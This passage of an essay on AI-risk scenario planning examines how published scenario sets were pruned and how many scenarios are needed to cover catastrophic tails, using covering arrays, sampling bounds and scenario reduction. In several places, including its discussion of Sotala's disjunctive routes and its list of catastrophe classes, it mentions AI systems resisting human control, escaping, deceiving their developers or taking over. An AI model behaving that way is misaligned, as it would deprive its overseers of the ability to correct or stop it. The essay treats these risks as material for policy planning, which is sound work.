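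A group usually still has too many combinations after the check, so it puts similar ones together, by discussion or with a clustering algorithm, and chooses a few to write up as stories.

### The UK set, from 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) contains five scenarios that the office built quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, with contributions from more than 70 experts. The office grouped 27 uncertainties into five factors: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each factor it wrote two "plausible but extreme" outcomes for 2030, which it admitted was an unrealistic simplification. That made 32 possible combinations. The office tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the office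 kept five that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

The office later scored the five on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means that AI is open to many developers and users, and a low score means that a few companies control it.

| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Use | Access | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
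| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Three of the five scenarios have high capability (4 or 5). Two of these also have good safety. The third, Unpredictable Advanced AI, has the lowest possible safety score, but people don't use AI much in it. So none of the five combines high capability, poor safety (1 or 2) and heavy use (3 or more). The "Wild West" comes close, but its AI is only moderately capable. Four of the original 32 combinations had all three features. The coherence check or the vote removed each of them, unless one became the "Wild West". The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) did include a future with all three features in its 2026 set.

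The gap matters most for accidents and loss of control. If few organisations depend on a capable AI system and it turns out to have a dangerous fault, they can switch it off. If the same system helps to run power grids, hospitals and banks, the fault could affect all of them at once, and switching the system off could also do serious harm. An AI system that resisted human control would also have far more infrastructure it could use. The Government Office for Science itself asks whether people could simply switch off AI that had become irreversibly embedded in society. But policymakers who test a plan against the five scenarios never have to answer that question for a system that is both very capable and badly unsafe.

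Deliberate attacks are different, because a small group with a powerful model could do great damage even if most people hardly used AI. The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario allows for that. The Knife's Edge scenario also includes a warning that one system may have become too general for anyone to test in all its uses. Workshop participants could start from that warning and ask what would happen if the safety score of 4 were wrong.

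The experts' judgements about pairs partly explain the gap. They thought high capability fitted best with poor safety, because safety rules tend to lag behind. But they matched heavy use with good safety, because people and businesses are more likely to use AI they trust. Together, these judgements suggest that highly capable AI will be unsafe and that people will therefore avoid it, which is the pattern in the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario. The judgements don't explain every part of that scenario, because the experts also matched high capability with tight control by big companies, whereas in the scenario anyone can get the models.

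The wording of the "use" axis probably made things worse. At the high end, people use AI every day, businesses tell them when they are using it, and the public feels positive about it. At the low end, use is limited and hidden, and the public feels negative. A world where hidden, unpopular and unreliable AI runs a large part of the economy doesn't fit either end. The office had combined several uncertainties that could have varied independently, so this world was hard to describe even before anyone checked for consistency. The group also included the level of misuse, which is missing from the descriptions of both ends.

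No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. The office wanted futures that would challenge policymakers, so it left out new UK policies and avoided mostly favourable scenarios. This is a sensible way to test policies, but cooperation among other countries doesn't depend on the UK alone, and a cooperative world can have catastrophes of its own. For example, if the great powers pooled their work in one project, whoever controlled it could abuse that power. The experts had also matched high cooperation with good safety, heavy use and controlled access. The Knife's Edge scenario has all three but scores only 2 for cooperation.

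The office kept some extreme outcomes apart from the scenarios as "wildcards", such as an AI system that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every mental task, or a leak of the leading company's models. It considered these possible but unlikely by 2030, and suggested that policymakers use them as shocks to test their plans. This is better than leaving them out, but the office still kept the most harmful outcomes out of its five scenarios because it thought them unlikely, and a team that uses only those scenarios will miss them.

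### The Centre for Future Generations set, from 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) narrowed its original 25 factors to nine core ones by asking which mattered most for decisions and which were most independent of one another. It dropped factors that mainly work through others or mainly result from them. Two factors that always move together don't need separate treatment.

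Before combining any factors, CFG also removed two that were already close to catastrophe. The first was AI going from doing half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. CFG dropped it because its effect would mostly be to increase the chance of misalignment, where AI pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. But such a jump would also leave governments almost no time to respond, which would matter even if the AI did what its owners wanted. The second was AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by shutting down military sites. CFG expected superintelligence to be able to undermine deterrence anyway.

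A dropped factor can still appear in a story. CFG also dropped disruption of Taiwan's chip supplies as a factor, but one of its endings, Hot War, includes an invasion of the island.

Each of the nine remaining factors either happens or doesn't, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The staff looked for pairs and triplets to discard, and published four rules. The table groups the rules by the kind of reason behind them and shows how many combinations each would remove on its own.

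| What the rule discards | Reason given | Combinations | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no international agreement | These can't all be true while companies lead AI development | 64 | Logically impossible, but only if the front-runner is American |
| A US–China AI race without automated AI research | Governments would not treat AI as so urgent | 128 | Judged implausible |
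| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy | 128 | Dropped to keep the number manageable |
| Neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI | Misalignment matters less if AI is less capable | 128 | Dropped to keep the number manageable |

The first rule, which comes closest to pure logic, discards futures that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead when there is no agreement. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of every competitor, and the US lead is narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner would therefore contradict a narrow US lead. A Chinese front-runner would not, since the US would be behind, but the rule discards that future too. (CFG's explanation of the rule describes the narrow lead as at least a year, but then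 even an American front-runner would cause no contradiction.) The rule applies only when there is no agreement, presumably because under an agreement the front-runner could be an international consortium.

The second rule is a judgement about how governments behave. CFG counts it as a race if both governments launch huge projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to outpace each other. CFG reasons that governments would not make AI such a priority until AI greatly speeds up its own development. But governments also act on what they expect. Each could start a project because it feared that the other was about to automate AI research. The danger would then come from their rivalry, even if neither could automate the research yet.

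CFG's third rule excludes the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because CFG wanted fewer scenarios and found misuse more useful for policy. This is a good choice for anyone worried about catastrophes, as it discards the milder version. However, the notation beside the rule marks the combination with failed guardrails, which would discard the dangerous version instead. The written explanation is more likely to be right, since the finished set includes Decentralised Mayhem, an ending with AI-driven cyberattacks.

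The last rule is the strangest because, taken literally, it discards every future in which AI research isn't automated and nobody knows how to align very capable AI. Both were true in 2024, when the project started. CFG probably meant that it didn't need separate scenarios for success and failure at alignment while AI is less capable. This is a reasonable way to save space, but AI that can't do its own research could still be misaligned and cause harm.

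Together, the four rules remove 302 of the 512 combinations, some of which break more than one rule, and leave 210. CFG had expected about ten scenarios to be enough to show the range without overwhelming readers, so its staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes by asking which differences would change the story for a decision maker. This grouping relied on judgement and reduced the number by a much larger factor than the rules did.

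CFG gives the example of escalation between the US and China, where AI research is automated, the US lead is narrow and there is no treaty. With those three factors fixed, the rules still allow 24 combinations. Some include a way to align very capable AI and others don't, and this difference could decide whether a race ends with one country dominating the others or with AI out of anyone's control. The finished set has an ending called Loss of Control, so the grouping didn't remove this kind of catastrophe, but it meant the set would show it in fewer settings.

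The five scenarios in the final version are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. By then, CFG had changed the archetypes in response to experts' comments and current events. For example, after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, CFG rewrote one ending of Take-off so that more countries and companies were developing advanced AI.

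### Fifteen million combinations and four scenarios

Another way to shorten the list is to let a computer group the possibilities according to experts' ratings. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 factors, including how suddenly AI improves, who develops it first and how well countries cooperate. In their calculation, four factors have four possible values and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. That makes 46 values in total, although they report 47.

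Instead, the researchers asked people to rate each value separately. They received 79 surveys on how likely the values were and 42 on how much the values would affect society and security. Respondents ranged from beginners to people working on AI safety, some of them at leading AI companies. One aim of the survey, according to the call for respondents, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk request for participation*, was to find unique combinations and perhaps new scenarios.

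Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings for each value, then joined the values in pairs and averaged again. This produced 1,120 pairs, which they sorted into four clusters using the k-means algorithm. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The algorithm therefore clustered pairs of values, not whole futures. The researchers then matched each value to one of the four clusters and wrote a story for each cluster.

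| Scenario | How AI develops | Where | When advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, with low capability | US or EU | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | At a moderate pace, with competing powers | The West | About 2042–2062 | Change too fast for institutions |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Through networks of interacting AI agents | The West | About 2042–2062 | Networks with the wrong goals |
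| Emergence | In a sudden take-off inside a closed programme | Asia | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

This procedure pulls the results toward the middle of what experts expect in more than one way, starting with averaging across people. If half the respondents think something is 10% likely and half think 90%, the average is 50%, which nobody believes. Views on AI risk can be that divided. Convergence Analysis cites a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters debated for months and still didn't agree on the risk of extinction from AI. More experienced respondents in the survey also gave ratings closer to the mean than beginners did. Kilian and colleagues think that experience leads to more moderate judgement, but the experienced respondents could also have read the same arguments.

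Averaging the pairs also makes an extreme value look milder when it is paired with a mild one. Respondents gave human-level AI an impact of 0.74 and a competitive take-off, in which governments and companies actively pursue rapid progress, an impact of 0.50, so the pair gets 0.62. Averaging is harder to defend for likelihoods. The same two values scored 51% and 55%, so the pair gets 53%. If these were probabilities, the chance of both together could not be more than 51%, and it would be about 28% if they were independent. The scores for the three possible arrival times for advanced AI don't behave like probabilities either, since 42%, 66% and 43% add up to 151%.

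The average also does not account for whether two possibilities are likely to occur together. A sudden take-off and a wait of more than 40 years get a joint score of 44%, although the researchers found a strong negative correlation between respondents' ratings of the two.

K-means then moves each centre to the average of its cluster. If a cluster has 99 pairs with an impact of 0.5 and one with an impact of 0.9, its centre is at 0.504. The unusual pair is still in the data, but it has almost no effect on the cluster the researchers describe.

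These steps didn't remove every tail outcome. Kilian and colleagues chose scenarios by impact as well as likelihood, so their set runs from mild to severe and includes Emergence, a catastrophic future they rated somewhat unlikely. Ranking by likelihood alone might have dropped it.

But one scenario, with its particular details, then has to represent nearly all the severe futures. Respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to appear in the US or Europe (78%, against 54% for Asia and the Pacific), but that the impact would be much greater if it appeared in Asia (0.66 against 0.20). This is probably why it appears in Asia in the severe scenario. As a result, the set has no sudden take-off in an American laboratory, although respondents' ratings suggest that this is more likely than one in Asia. The set has a similar gap for misuse, which is the main danger only in the scenario where AI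 is weakest.

More broadly, Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios describe clusters of expert forecasts, so they are only as accurate as those forecasts. Experts' expectations of AI also go out of date quickly. Three of the four scenarios put advanced AI after 2042, but in three of the five scenarios that GO-Science published in 2026, AI can do most remote workers' tasks by 2030.

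### The case for keeping contradictions

A deeper objection is that surprises often come from combinations that look contradictory. In the 1960s, many economists thought that high inflation and high unemployment would not last long together. In the 1970s, several rich countries had both for years. A planning group that checked pairs of conditions for consistency in 1965 would probably have ruled out this combination, making its scenarios less useful.

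Evidence also counts against the link that the UK experts saw between good safety and heavy use. According to GO-Science, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. In the same year, AI systems crossed a threshold at which they could substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. Use clearly grew despite the greater danger, though this is still far from the worst case on the safety axis. GO-Science also concedes that another link, from high capability to wide adoption, could fail if laws, costs or public distrust held adoption back.

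Such links depend on causes that can change. Safe AI attracts more users only if people notice when AI is unsafe and have an alternative. They may not notice if the faults are rare or the AI is hidden inside other products, and a company may adopt unreliable AI because its competitors have. If a group strikes out the combination of heavy use and poor safety, it stops thinking about how the two could occur together and misses the chance to find these explanations and watch for them.

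On the other hand, planners need some check, because nobody can read 15 million combinations and some of them are nonsense. No plan can be tested against a story in which an American company is both more and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. Even a logically possible combination may need too much luck to be worth considering, as Shell's planners found with the three miracles. The objection is therefore strongest against groups that treat every kind of misfit alike.

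A group could instead delete only real contradictions and separately list the pairs that merely seem odd, along with the harm they might do. This would remove few combinations, at most 64 of the 512 in the case of CFG. The group would still have to choose a handful, but it could choose some for their severity, including a few that most members found hard to believe.

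## How much a few scenarios can contain

Whether four or five scenarios are too few depends on what the set is meant to contain. There is very little chance that any of four detailed stories will come true, but six well-chosen scenarios can include every possible combination of conditions for any two of ten factors.

### One exact story or a region of futures

Adding detail to a story may make it more convincing, but can never make it more probable. Suppose the security department writes a story with ten features, such as the year of a treaty, the countries that sign it and the accident that brought them together. If each feature has an 80% chance of coming true, given that all the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With twenty such features it is about 1%. This doesn't assume that the features are independent, because each 80% already takes the earlier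 features into account. The 80% is probably generous, since few forecasters would be that sure of the year of a treaty.

Writing more stories doesn't help much. Suppose each feature has one alternative, with a 20% chance that is independent of the other features. The four most likely ten-feature stories have a combined probability of about 19%, and the four most likely twenty-feature stories about 2%.

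As Wright and Goodwin warned, a detailed story almost never comes true exactly. But planners can treat it as representing a region of similar futures, such as all those that match it in at least eight of the ten features. On the same assumptions, this region has a probability of about 68%, more than six times that of the exact story. The four boxes of a matrix can even cover every possible future, if "rapid progress" means anything above a certain speed and "stalled progress" means anything below it. Kaplan and Garrick's categories work this way.

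The 68% region contains 56 combinations of features, but the department has tested its plan against only one of them. Another future in the region might differ from the story only in the year of the treaty, which may not matter, or only in whether anyone can download a model that helps to make pathogens, which matters a great deal. So a group can easily gain probability coverage by claiming a wide region for its scenario, but for plan coverage it also has to show which features could change without changing the result of the test.

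### Many unlikely routes to disaster

Catastrophe can be likely even if each scenario leading to it is unlikely, because there may be many such scenarios. Sotala (2018) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. Most discussion had followed one storyline, in which a research group builds such a system and it becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics correctly objected that this required many specific things to happen. Sotala responded by looking for risks of the form "A or B or C", where any one of these events would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

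Suppose there are 20 independent routes to disaster, each with a 0.5% chance. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. If planners name four of the routes, the chance of a disaster from at least one of those four is about 2%. Their set leaves out most of the danger, even though each missing route looks negligible.

A single route to catastrophe can depend on many features. If 24 independent features each have an 80% chance, the chance of all 24 occurring is about 0.5%. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes conjunctive and disjunctive models as simplifications. A conjunctive model requires several conditions together, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough. A real disaster might happen if two conditions are both true, or if a third one is.

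In Sotala's routes, an AI system wouldn't have to be superintelligent to do enormous damage if it were good enough at something like biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It wouldn't have to escape either, because its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, or follow its advice so faithfully that it was in control anyway. Sotala's summary table lists two levels of strategic advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, and either one AI or several. That makes 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 combinations, leaving out the table's remaining factor, how capable an AI must be before it turns on people. Sotala wrote up four of them as examples. Some of the others may make little sense, but all 324 belong to one threat class, loss of control.

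The 9.5% total assumes that the 20 disasters are independent. If they always happened together, the total would be only 0.5%, and a single scenario could contain all of it. If no two could happen together, the total would be 10%. Dependence can therefore lower the total a lot but raise it only slightly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out dependencies between events. Some dependence seems likely, because a race between companies could weaken safeguards against several kinds of disaster at once. A future with one disaster would then be more likely to have a second, and a plan that works for either alone might not work for both.

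The routes may also differ in probability. If four had a 2% chance each and the other sixteen 0.1% each, the total would be about 9.2%, and the four likeliest would account for 7.8 percentage points of that. A small set could then contain most of the tail's probability, as long as the planners knew which four to choose. Even experts who have debated AI's risks for months disagree about how large they are.

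### Scenarios drawn at random

Planners who don't know where the danger lies could draw futures at random, if they had a model to draw them from. Let *p* be the probability of the tail, meaning all the catastrophic futures together. If the draws are independent, all *n* of them miss the tail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one catastrophe, the planners need

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

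| Probability of the tail | Draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance that four draws include one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 34% |
| 1% | 299 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.4% |

The number of draws needed is roughly 3 divided by *p*. By the same arithmetic, three thousand accident-free reactor-years were reassuring and ten were not. Seeing every kind of disaster at least once takes even more draws. In the example with 20 routes, planners would need about 1,200 random futures for a 95% chance of doing so.

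However, scenario planners choose their scenarios rather than drawing them at random. Someone who wants a story about an engineered pandemic can write one, and a group that pushes its axes to extremes is deliberately looking for tail outcomes. One deliberate choice can include an outcome that might take 299 random draws to find. So the formula doesn't set a minimum size for a scenario set, and a set of four isn't inadequate just because it has fewer than 299 scenarios.

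Drawing scenarios at random from a model has an advantage over choosing them deliberately, because it doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. If the model can produce a kind of catastrophe that nobody has thought of, enough draws will probably include it. Planners who choose extreme scenarios themselves will find only the kinds of extremes they already suspect, and they can't calculate the chance that they have missed one.

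### Testing a plan on sampled futures

Random sampling also provides a guarantee about plans. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti ask how often a plan that works in every future of a random sample will fail in new ones. In their set-up, a planner draws *N* futures independently and chooses the cheapest plan that meets the requirements in all of them. The plan consists of *d* adjustable quantities. The problem must be convex, which means roughly that if two plans work in a given future, any mixture of them works there too.

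Let *V* be the probability that the chosen plan fails in a new future from the same source. Since the sample is random, the planner might be unlucky and draw only easy futures. Campi and Garatti prove that the chance of ending up with a plan whose *V* is greater than some level *ε* is at most

Σ C(*N*, *i*) *ε*ⁱ (1 − *ε*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *d* − 1,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* futures out of *N*.

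Suppose the security department is deciding only how many doses of a vaccine to store. Then *d* is 1, and the sum reduces to (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. If the department draws 299 futures and stores enough for the worst of them, it can be 95% confident that a new future has at most a 1% chance of requiring more. The number of futures is the same as before, but the result now applies to the plan as well as the sample.

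A plan with more adjustable quantities needs more draws, because the planner can fit it more closely to the sample. Campi and Garatti show that if a plan has *d* adjustable quantities, at most *d* of the sampled futures determine it, meaning that removing any one of them would change the plan. The other futures serve as tests that the plan has passed. With ten quantities, a planner needs 2,942 draws to have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending up with a plan that fails more than 1% of the time.

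The guarantee is nearly useless for a sample the size of a normal scenario set. With four random futures and one adjustable quantity, the department could be 95% confident only that its plan would fail in at most about 53% of futures. With four adjustable quantities, the figure would be about 99%. Planners who deliberately choose severe scenarios may well do better, but they would need a different argument to show it.

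Even a large sample may not help with catastrophes, because the theorem limits how often a plan fails, not how much harm those failures cause. If catastrophes make up 1% of futures, a plan that fails in every one of them and works everywhere else has a failure rate of only 1%. To be 95% confident that the vaccine stock would be too small in at most a tenth of the catastrophes, the department would need to limit the failure rate to 0.1%, which requires 2,995 draws. It could instead draw only from catastrophic futures, since Campi and Garatti allow the probabilities to represent the importance of different cases, but it would first need a way to generate such futures.

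*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) drops some of the theory's earlier restrictions. It calculates the guarantee from the number of sampled cases that turn out to determine the decision, so planners don't have to rely on *d*. It also lets them certify requirements that nobody considered when designing the plan. Planners don't need to know the probabilities, but the sampled cases still have to be independent draws from the process that will produce future cases. Engineers can get such draws by measuring a machine many times, but nobody can observe several hundred futures of advanced AI. A guarantee based on simulated futures would apply only to the simulation.

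### The worst corner

A single scenario is enough to bound the severity of every future in the model if harm is monotonic, meaning that making any factor worse never reduces the harm, whatever the other factors are. Changing the factors of any future to their worst values one at a time then never lowers the harm, and it ends at the scenario where every factor is at its worst. No other future can therefore be more harmful than that scenario, however many factors there are. If the harm that remains under a particular plan is monotonic, and the plan works in that scenario, it works everywhere else in the model.

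*Problem-driven scenario generation* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2015) gives the example of a delivery network. When customers demand more, the cost of transport and unmet orders goes up, whichever depots the company has built. The paper uses this to identify futures a planner can ignore when studying the worst 5%. If more than 5% of all futures are worse than a given future on every factor, that future can't be among the worst 5% for any plan. A planner can apply this rule without knowing how large the losses are.

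The corner is less useful if it is so bad that no plan works there. A stockpile that would save most people in nine catastrophes out of ten would fail there, just as having no stockpile would, so the department would need some milder scenarios to tell its options apart. Describing the corner also doesn't show how likely it is, so a department that prepared only for it might spend far too much.

### Every pair in six scenarios

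Many dangers require only two or three particular things to go wrong. Planners can therefore choose scenarios so that every pair of conditions appears in at least one of them. Ten factors with two possible conditions each have 1,024 full combinations but only 180 pairs of conditions, and a single scenario contains 45 of those pairs.

Mathematicians call a set that includes every such pair a covering array. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum size for two-valued factors, which several researchers worked out independently around 1970. Five scenarios are enough for four factors, but five to ten factors require six. The UK government used five scenarios built from five factors, so they couldn't have contained every pair, whichever scenarios the experts had kept.

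In the first of the six scenarios, all ten factors are bad. Each factor is good in exactly three of the other five scenarios, and because there are ten ways to choose three out of five, each factor can have a different set of three. In the table, A to J are the factors, a plus sign means good, and a minus sign means bad.

| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
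| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| 5 | − | + | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 6 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |

Every factor is bad in scenario 1, so the set includes the worst combination. Each factor is good in a different group of three of the other five scenarios. Any two of these groups overlap, so any two factors are both good in at least one scenario. Because the groups differ, each of the two factors is also good in some scenario where the other is bad.

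The number of scenarios needed grows very slowly with the number of factors. If the roughly 124 sticky notes from the planning workshop had each taken one of two values, ten scenarios could have contained every pair of values from different notes. The size of the set depends mainly on how many conditions must occur together. The next table gives the minimum number of scenarios for ten factors, using the values that Lawrence and colleagues list. As of 2011, mathematicians knew only a range for five and six conditions.

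| Conditions that must occur together | Scenarios needed to include every such combination |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 48–56 |
| 6 | 96–116 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

Twelve scenarios can contain every triple for up to eleven factors. With more factors, the exact minimum number of scenarios is hard to find. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) proved that the minimum is 18 for 17 to 20 factors, using a computer search that took almost 512 days. Planners rarely need the exact minimum, since a set with one or two extra scenarios still contains every triple.

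Software testers use covering arrays to choose which settings of a program to try. According to Hiess and Kampel, analyses of past failures show that combinations of at most four to six inputs cause most failures. If AI catastrophes were similar, a set of scenarios that included every pair of conditions would miss many of them, and covering the larger combinations of ten factors would require between 24 and about 100 scenarios. But nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to analyse. Planners also have a harder job than testers, because a program may crash when it runs with a dangerous pair of settings, while someone has to notice what a dangerous pair of conditions in a scenario would do together.

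### Reversals, deletions and missing factors

The worst corner, which combines the bad end of every factor, doesn't give an upper bound on harm if the worse end of one factor depends on another factor. Suppose that under open access, when anyone can run powerful AI, misuse causes 50 units of harm, whatever the leading companies intend. Under closed access, when only those companies can run it, the harm is 5 units if their leaders are honest and 80 if they want to seize power. If the planners think both kinds of leader are equally likely, they expect 50 units of harm from open access and 42.5 from closed access, so they label open access as bad. Their worst corner then combines open access with power-hungry leaders, which causes 50 units of harm, while closed access with the same leaders causes 80.

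A set that includes every pair of values would contain this future, because it depends on only two conditions. But suppose leaders can seize power only if AI progress is also very fast, which adds a third condition. In the table of six scenarios, let factor A be the pace of progress, B the leaders' intentions and D access, with open access again labelled as bad. The catastrophe requires A and B to be bad and D to be good, and none of the six scenarios has that combination. A set of twelve scenarios that covered every triple would include it.

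Both results also fail if the group deletes the wrong scenario. Scenario 1, in which all ten factors are bad, looks like one that a consistency check would remove. The UK exercise may have removed its future with highly capable, unsafe and heavily used AI in this way. Without scenario 1, the group loses its upper bound on harm and 15 of the 45 pairs of bad values, including A with J, which are both bad only in that scenario.

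If the factors cannot all be bad at once, deleting that combination does no harm, but it may leave no single worst case. With three factors, for example, three combinations each have two bad values and one good one. None of them is worse than the others in every respect, so the group needs to keep all three.

A missing factor is harder to deal with. If nobody lists whether AI systems from different companies can coordinate, none of the scenarios will specify it, and readers will probably assume that things stay as they are. The harm could then be greater than in the supposed worst corner. Writing more scenarios from the same list doesn't solve this, even if the group writes all 1,024. Past accidents include whatever caused them, listed or not, so a department that tests its plans against them may discover a factor it had left out, though only one that has already done some damage.

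### Shrinking a large set without losing the tail

Planners of power grids and investment portfolios often have too many scenarios. They use stochastic programming, a family of methods for finding the best decision when the future is uncertain. Each scenario is a set of numbers with a probability, and adding scenarios makes the computation take longer. *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003) therefore presents methods for finding the subset of a given size, with new probabilities, that is closest to the original set. In one test on electricity demand, removing half of the scenarios preserved about 90% of the accuracy.

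One common way to measure closeness is by how far probability has to move to turn one set of scenarios into another. *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (2026) describes a version in which the planner moves the probability of each deleted scenario to one that remains, and the measure depends on how far the probability moves.

Suppose the only uncertain quantity is harm, which has a 50% chance of being 0, a 49% chance of being 10 and a 1% chance of being 100. The planner can keep only two of these three futures. The probability of the dropped future moves to the nearest one kept, and the error is that probability times the difference in harm. Dropping the catastrophe gives an error of 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, compared with 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 for the middle future and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the harmless one, so the planner who minimizes error drops the catastrophe. Expected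 harm then falls only from 5.9 to 5, so the smaller set still looks like a good approximation, but the average harm in the worst 1% of cases falls from 100 to 10.

That average over the worst cases is called conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure of tail risk. Fairbrother and colleagues explain that methods that approximate the whole distribution tend to spread their scenarios evenly across it, leaving few for the tail. *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework* (Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports that such methods often exclude extreme scenarios. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) compares two such methods with random sampling and concludes that a closer match to the full distribution doesn't necessarily preserve the part of the tail that matters for the decision.

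These methods don't always delete the catastrophe. If its harm in the example were 1,000, the penalty for moving its probability would be 9.9, and the planner would delete the middle future instead. In practice, though, these methods usually measure the distance between conditions, such as demand or prices, rather than between harms. Two AI futures could have the same chip supply, treaties and number of users, and differ only in whether one company's model leaks. A method that compares conditions would treat them as similar and might merge them, even if the leak led to a pandemic.

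Fairbrother and colleagues start from the decisions instead. For each decision the planner could make, they find the futures that would be among its worst, for example the worst 5%. They call the set of all these futures the risk region. A future outside it isn't among the worst for any decision, so under mild conditions the planner can merge everything outside into a single scenario without changing the measure of tail risk. Their procedure draws futures at random, keeps those in the risk region and averages the rest into one. If 95% of futures are outside the region, a planner who wants four scenarios inside it needs about 80 draws on average and finishes with five scenarios, including the averaged one.

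They tested this on portfolios of five and ten shares from the FTSE 100, for which they could calculate the lowest possible tail risk exactly. For each size of scenario set, they built 100 sets, chose a portfolio with each, and compared its tail risk with that minimum. At every size, their sets led to better portfolios than ordinary random sampling did, and the results varied less. However, merging the ordinary futures can distort the average loss, so planners who also care about the average may need several scenarios to represent those futures.

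A group planning for AI could copy this layout without the mathematics. It would list the policies under discussion and identify the futures that could ruin each one. It would then use one scenario for all the futures in which every policy would be adequate, and the remaining scenarios for the dangerous futures. The UK office did nearly the opposite by leaving the most extreme outcomes to its wildcards.

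The layout saves less effort when there are many factors. Fairbrother and colleagues found that as they added more shares, the proportion of futures they could merge shrank towards zero, though more slowly when the shares tended to rise and fall together. With enough factors and possible decisions, almost every future is among the worst for at least one decision. A group that wants a short list of dangerous AI futures therefore has to first narrow down the policies it is considering.

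## Which AI catastrophes the published sets include

Type coverage is easier to check than probability coverage or plan coverage, because it takes only a list of catastrophes and the patience to read the scenarios. The answer depends on what is on the list. Six classes make a reasonable start:

- loss of control: an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can't stop it
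- AI-assisted biological attack: people use AI to make and release a pathogen
- AI-assisted cyberattack: people use AI to break into or disable computer systems that many others depend on
- extreme concentration of power: a company, a government or a faction uses AI to dominate everyone else
- war between great powers: competition over AI, or weapons developed with it, leads rivals such as the US and China to fight
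- gradual loss of human influence: people hand so many decisions to AI that they no longer steer the economy or the state, even if every system obeys its user.

The classes call for different protections. A vaccine stockpile won't help against a coup, and a treaty between governments won't stop a company's model from deceiving the company. Some events could fit two classes, so it helps to ask who decides to cause the harm. If an escaped AI system killed people with a pathogen, for example, that would count as loss of control.

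*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) has a very similar list, which came out of a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025. The list puts biological and cyber attacks in one class, although the defences against the two have little in common. It also includes the economic and military decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. This is a different sort of problem from the other five, because it would be a serious loss for those countries but a gain for their rivals.

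Some possible harms have no class of their own among the six. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention accidents in finance, defence or air traffic control, where powerful but unreliable AI could fail without anyone attacking it, and the possibility that a superintelligent system could suffer. Chemical weapons, mass unemployment and the collapse of trust in news also have no separate class. A more serious problem is that people who draw up such lists read the same research as people who write scenarios. If nobody in the field has thought of some kind of catastrophe, it will be missing from both the lists and the scenarios, and comparing them won't reveal the gap.

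### Six sets side by side

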